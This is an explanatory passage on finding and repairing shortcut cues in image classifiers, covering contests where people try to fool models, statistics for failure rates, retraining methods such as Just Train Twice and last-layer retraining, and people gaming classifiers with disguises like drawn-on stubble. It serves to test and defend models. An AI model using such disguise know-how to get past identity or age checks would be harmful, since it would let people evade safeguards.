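If sixty attempts to fool the model with hats all fail, the success rate for that kind of attempt is probably below about 5 per cent. Those failures provide no evidence about somersaults, and little about what a more skilled player could do or how the same hats would work in different light.

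If six people made ten attempts each, the bound may be much higher. At the extreme, each person either always succeeds or always fails, so there are effectively six attempts and the upper bound is 39 per cent. Statisticians handle cases in between by dividing the number of attempts by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, the 60 attempts count as about 16, and the upper bound is about 17 per cent. Testers cannot estimate ρ from 60 failures, because the results do not vary. They have to assume a value or, better, recruit more people and ask each for fewer attempts.

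The more cues investigators test, the more likely they are to flag one that has no effect. If they run independent tests on 20 cues that have no effect, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. This is another reason to test the chosen cue on new pictures.

A fooling rate depends on both the model's weakness and the players' effort. Counting attempts instead of players keeps extra tries from inflating the rate, as they did in Stang's count of men who passed at least once. But players with more time, better pay or a live score may also choose better attempts. One model can look more robust than another only because its testers gave up sooner.

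To compare two models, organisers could randomly assign each player to one of them and give all players the same instructions, time and reward. The result would show how the models compare under that kind of search, but not how often either fails in ordinary use.

### Examples collected against one model

In the written-question contests, organisers kept questions that had fooled a particular model, which can distort later comparisons between models. Two models might each answer 20 per cent of questions wrongly, with unrelated errors. On a test made up only of questions the first model got wrong, the first would score zero and the second 80 per cent, although they are equally accurate overall. If the second model also got half of those questions wrong, it would score 50 per cent. Its score therefore depends on how much its errors overlap with the first model's.

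Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using such collections as benchmarks for language models. They argue that selecting examples this way guarantees low scores for current models but obscures the abilities a benchmark is supposed to measure. One reason is that the selection can remove whatever the original model already does well. If the original model answers every colour question correctly, the collection will contain none, and will not reveal that a newer model is bad at them.

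In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested how useful examples written to fool a model are for training. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about a text, either trying to fool a model or with no model involved, then trained models on each set. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other collections of that kind, but worse on a varied set of questions from other sources. Because the assignment was random, differences between the workers are unlikely to explain these results. The study used only text, however, and the tradeoff could be different for images.

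Organisers can respond to these criticisms by using several models and retraining them between rounds, as Li and colleagues did. Developers still need an ordinary test set, though, because these changes do not restore the easy questions that people never submitted or that organisers discarded.

The bias also matters less if the aim is to diagnose one model rather than rank several. Someone who wants to know whether a particular classifier relies on hard hats has good reason to concentrate on its mistakes. But she shouldn't treat the share of hard hats among those mistakes as the share in ordinary use, or assume that other models have the same weakness. To avoid this, she can describe the suspected cue in words and collect new pictures that fit the description without first checking how any model responds to them. Gao and colleagues tested their AdaVision topics in much this way, and the failure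 rate remained high.

### When the cue is legitimate evidence

Even when all the other checks suggest a shortcut, the model may not be using one, because the cue may be relevant to the task. If the task is to find people wearing protective equipment, a classifier should respond to a hard hat. Wang and Lu limit their remedy to cues whose removal leaves the right answer unchanged, since removing part of the object may change what the picture shows. Developers should write down the intended task before the test, so they cannot decide afterwards that an embarrassing cue was legitimate.

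Many cues are relevant but not decisive. A hard hat is real evidence that someone works in construction, and a person looking at a blurred photograph would reasonably use it. But a model may give the hat more weight than better evidence, such as a suit and a desk. Investigators can measure this by showing people the same pairs of pictures. If the hat changes 70 per cent of the model's answers but only 5 per cent of people's, the model is giving it too much weight. If it changes 60 per cent of people's answers, the pictures are probably misleading.

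The presence of a cue can also be good evidence even when its absence is not. Something that walks like a person probably is one, so a detector may reasonably use walking as a sign that somebody is there. But people also crawl, somersault and sit in wheelchairs, so a detector is using a shortcut if it concludes that nobody is there because nothing is walking.

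## Repairing the model and testing it again

Once investigators have confirmed a shortcut, the developers can collect pictures that break the correlation, retrain some or all of the model, add another source of evidence, or stop using the model for the task. The right choice depends largely on whether the model has learned to detect the intended evidence but gives it too little weight, or never learned to detect it.

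### Collecting pictures that break the correlation

To correct the hard-hat shortcut, the developers would photograph more builders without hats and more office workers with them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how much such pictures help. They trained the same type of network on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4 per cent when every background matched, 73.8 per cent when 95 per cent matched, and 91.9 per cent when half matched.

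*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a large model may also memorise the exceptions instead of learning from them. Developers should add exceptions to both categories, because adding them to only one can create a new shortcut. This may have happened when researchers drew stubble only on children's faces.

Editing existing pictures is cheaper, but mistakes in the edits can greatly reduce accuracy. In the single-author preprint *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested this with pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. Training on pictures with randomly replaced backgrounds brought accuracy on the worst combination to 93.4 per cent. When 5 per cent of the edited pictures showed the wrong kind of bird for their label, accuracy fell to 63.4 per cent. Edits can also fail to remove the cue. When an image generator made the changes,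 only 14 to 43 per cent of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of the edited pictures before training on them.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

If the collection already contains some exceptions, developers can make them count for more. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in three steps:

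1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop early, before it can memorise the exceptions.
2. List all the training pictures that this model gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on the full collection, with each listed picture repeated λ times.

The second model minimises

λ × (total error on the listed pictures) + (total error on the other pictures)

where "error" is the usual training penalty for giving the right label a low probability.

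The list identifies the exceptions only roughly. On Waterbirds, it included 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land. These pictures made up 19.1 per cent of the list, compared with 1.2 per cent of the training pictures. The rest of the list showed other combinations of bird and background, including some waterbirds on water, which the first model probably missed because waterbirds were rare.

Developers need some pictures with background labels to choose λ and decide when to stop training the first model, but they do not have to label the background in every training picture. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst combination fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent. Ordinary training reached 72.6 per cent when the researchers used the labels to tune it. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled pictures kept accuracy at 86.9 per cent, but with half as many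 it dropped to 76.0 per cent. Labelling so few pictures takes little work, but developers have to know which cue to label, and human testing can help them find it.

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023), in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, try to do without naming the cue. They first train a very small network, which can learn only simple rules. Each picture then gets the weight

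*w* = 1 − probability the small network gives to the right label

A picture that the small network labels correctly with 98 per cent confidence gets a weight of 0.02, so the large network learns little from it. In tests with planted coloured lines and noise patterns, this weighting reduced the large network's reliance on the shortcut but slightly lowered its ordinary accuracy. The method assumes that simple rules are probably shortcuts, so it may discard good evidence that is easy to learn, and it may miss a shortcut too complex for the small network.

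### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the features from earlier layers into a score for each label. If those features describe both the bird and the background, developers may only need to change how much each one counts. Kirichenko and colleagues found good evidence of this when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network that had scored 38.4 per cent on its worst combination of bird and background then scored 94 per cent, so it had learned to recognise the birds.

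Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Assemble a small set of pictures with equal numbers of each combination of label and cue.
3. Run the network on this set and record the features that reach the last layer.
4. Discard the old last layer and train a new one on these features, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore irrelevant ones.

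The researchers repeated the last step with ten random balanced sets and averaged the results. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) compares how much information different methods need. Group DRO trains the model to do well on whichever combination it currently handles worst, and it needs a cue label for every training picture. Retraining the last layer needs labels only for the balanced set.

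Kirichenko and colleagues compare the methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. Only 1 per cent of the training pictures show blond men. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Pictures that need cue labels | Waterbirds, worst combination | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst combination | CelebA, average |
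|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Just Train Twice | Those used to choose settings | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| New last layer | The small balanced set and those used to choose settings | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Group DRO | All training pictures and those used to choose settings | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

All three repairs lower average accuracy, because the average gives most weight to combinations in which the shortcut works. Developers who judged a repair by the average alone would reject it.

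A new last layer cannot use evidence that the network has not extracted. In Alavi's bird experiment, which used a network already trained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer on edited pictures raised accuracy on the worst combination to 95.7 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent for retraining the whole network. With a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, retraining the last layer gave 19.0 per cent and retraining the whole network gave 71.3 per cent. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) found that networks can also discard important information before the last layer, and got better results by training the new classifier on features from all layers.

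Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that penalties on the features a model uses can suppress the real evidence along with the shortcut.

### Adding evidence or withdrawing the model

Developers can also train a model on images with the location of the evidence marked. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of lung disease with outlines of the lungs, because such models can rely on borders and text marks. A second network learned to distinguish the classifier's heatmaps from the outlines, while the classifier learned to produce the right diagnosis and a heatmap that the second network would classify as an outline. The researchers report better focus on the lungs and greater robustness.

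After this training, a heatmap centred on the lungs is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the training rewarded such heatmaps directly. A better test is to change the borders and text and check whether the diagnosis changes. The outlines also cover the whole lung, so the training does not discourage the model from using a misleading cue inside it.

A second check, such as another sensor or a document, helps most if the same trick does not fool both checks. Suppose a disguise fools a face check in 30 per cent of attempts and a second check in 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, the disguise fools both in 3 per cent of attempts. If every attempt that fools the second check also fools the face check, the disguise fools both in 10 per cent, and the face check adds no protection against it.

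Sometimes a repair shows that the model was never good at the task. Alavi's cat-and-dog network scored 99.2 per cent on ordinary test pictures, which contained four planted cues, but could reach only about 73 per cent from the animals alone. If that is too low for the intended use, the developers should find better evidence or withdraw the model. They should also withdraw it if a picture cannot show the answer, as when a model has to infer happiness from a smile, which anyone can pose.

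### When one repair exposes another shortcut

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars test to study models with two shortcuts. In the training pictures, the background and the nearby object each match the type of car 95 per cent of the time, so both are misleading in only 0.25 per cent of pictures. The table shows how many percentage points a model's accuracy drops from its level on the usual mix of pictures when one or both cues are misleading.

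| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New last layer, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New last layer, object labels only | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
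| Just Train Twice, first model stopped after one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model stopped after two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Repairing one shortcut made the model more vulnerable to the other. With Just Train Twice, the outcome depended on when the first model stopped training. After one pass through the training pictures, that model's answers matched the background 82.6 per cent of the time and the object 60.6 per cent, so its mistakes were mostly on pictures with a misleading background. After a second pass, both figures were about 71 per cent, and its mistakes included more pictures with a misleading object.

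Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures reduced one network's overall accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Retraining the last layer of a similar network with varied backgrounds made it less reliant on backgrounds, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30 before retraining. This result is less convincing than those from UrbanCars because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

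The researchers' own remedy trains a separate last layer for each type of altered picture, plus another layer that sets the weight of each. On UrbanCars it reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Developers can use it only for shortcuts they already know about.

Alavi offers an explanation in which, for simplicity, each cue adds to or subtracts from the score for the right answer. Suppose the car itself contributes 2 points, the background 3 and the object 2. If only the background is misleading, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the model is right. If developers then remove the object's influence, the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong. The background still counts for 3 points, but the object no longer offsets it. A larger loss after a repair therefore does not prove that the model now relies more on the other cue.

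In this simplified model, the repair never worsens the result for the worst combination, in which both cues are misleading. The total rises from −3 to −1, although the answer is still wrong. The experiment with birds and watermarks followed the same pattern. Training on varied backgrounds reduced accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, but raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. Training on both varied backgrounds and varied watermarks raised accuracy on the worst combination to 98.2 per cent.

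The theory covers only simple linear models, and AI tools helped to draft its proofs. In deep networks, most of the large changes went in the predicted direction, but some predictions failed. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, a common type of neural network, but it also does not settle how shortcuts interact.

### Repeating the old test and starting a new search

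After repairing a model, investigators should repeat the old cue test to check whether the repair worked. They should then ask people who took no part in the original search to look for new failures, which may reveal shortcuts that the old one was masking.

The repaired model may have trained on the pictures from the old test, so repeating the test requires new ones. The new test should include suppression, imitation and the same control changes. Investigators should also report results for each combination of cues, because one combination can get worse even when the average and the worst combination both improve.

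A model may have a low flip rate only because other shortcuts support the same answer. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight planted cues and found that changing one cue rarely changed the answer. A test based on flips found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on changes in the score found all eight cues. This is another reason to record scores and to change suspected cues together as well as separately.

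In the new search, players should not know which cue the developers repaired, or they may spend their time on variations of it. Some players should play against the old model for comparison. If players find a new cue in the repaired model, investigators test it under controlled conditions, the developers repair the model again, and both tests start over. Comparing the repaired model with one given the same amount of ordinary extra training also helps, as AdaVision's repair results showed.

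Developers still need to run these tests even if a repair method has good published results. Li and colleagues used both sets of labels to give a model a new last layer, and the repaired model was about 44.5 per cent accurate on UrbanCars when both cues were misleading. Alavi reports 86.9 per cent accuracy on the worst combination for the same method and benchmark. Differences in how the two studies trained the underlying network may explain the gap, but developers cannot assume that their model will get the better result.

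### When people have a reason to change their cues

Even a thorough retest describes the people and pictures in the test. Once a model decides who gets something, people have a reason to change the cues it uses. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game. The designer first publishes a classifier. A person with the original features *x* then chooses the features *y* that maximise

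benefit of the decision for *y* − cost of changing from *x* to *y*

The designer wants the decision to be right for the person's original features, and has to choose the classifier with this response in mind.

Whether a cue is safe depends on how much someone would gain by faking it, as well as on how hard it is to fake. Suppose a camera opens the gate of a building site to anyone the model labels a builder, and getting in is worth £40 to an outsider. If the model relies on hard hats and a hat costs £10, the outsider gains £30 by buying one. If it relies on skilled bricklaying instead, and learning that skill costs £600, the outsider would lose £560 and so stays away. Builders already have both the hat and the skill, so neither rule costs them anything. But if the site holds equipment worth £1,000 to a thief, learning to lay bricks is worth the £600.

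Designers can also raise the pass mark. Suppose people with a score of at least 50 qualify, and anyone will raise their score by up to 20 points to be accepted. With a pass mark of 50, everyone who starts at 30 or above gets in. Raising the pass mark to 70 keeps out those who start below 50, but qualified people who start below 70 now have to raise their scores too. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) discusses this burden on qualified people. In an age check, a higher pass mark may stop children with drawn-on stubble, but it also turns away young people who are old enough and have not tried to look older.

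Hardt and colleagues show that designers can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier under certain assumptions about the effort people need to change their features, for example that reaching a given set of features takes a fixed amount of effort however a person gets there. Without such assumptions, even finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable. In experiments on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a small amount of gaming and their estimates of the effort were inaccurate. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses their definition and examines the easier goal of finding a locally optimal classifier.

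Under the definition, every change counts as gaming, because the decision is judged against the person's original features. This is reasonable for age, since stubble doesn't make anyone older. But someone who learns to lay bricks may really become a builder. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that designers cannot reward real improvement without knowing which features cause the outcome they care about.

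Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. If reading the books helps children learn, a family that buys and reads more of them improves the child's prospects, while a family that fills its attic with unread books is gaming the school. The correlation between books and success cannot distinguish these cases. Neither can suppression and imitation tests, because they show what changes the model's answer, not what changes the correct answer.

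### Keeping the cues secret or disclosing them

Keeping a model's cues secret can slow attempts to game it, since people have to find a cue before they can fake it. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because the cues may leak and outsiders can often infer them from the model's decisions. They accept that some classifiers may still need secrecy to perform well.

People can learn cues by trial and share them, as children have done with age checks. Suppose 5 per cent of disguises work, and ten friends try five each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts per account slows each friend down but does not stop them from pooling what they learn. Secrecy protects easily faked cues least, because they are the easiest to try. If faking a cue takes more money or effort than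 the decision is worth, the cue needs little protection, and the organisation can usually disclose it safely.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from repeating the cue tests, and makes it harder for people the model wrongly rejects to find out why. If the model relies on a cue that is easy to fake, and the organisation cannot yet fix this, the organisation could give independent testers full access and publish the flip rates and the groups most affected, but withhold the exact disguise until the model is repaired. It would need to set a date for full disclosure, or the secrecy could become permanent.

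The organisation should repeat the tests after launch, whatever it discloses. If outsiders start wearing hard hats, a hard hat becomes weaker evidence that someone is a builder than it was in the training pictures, and the model's accuracy will fall even though the model hasn't changed.
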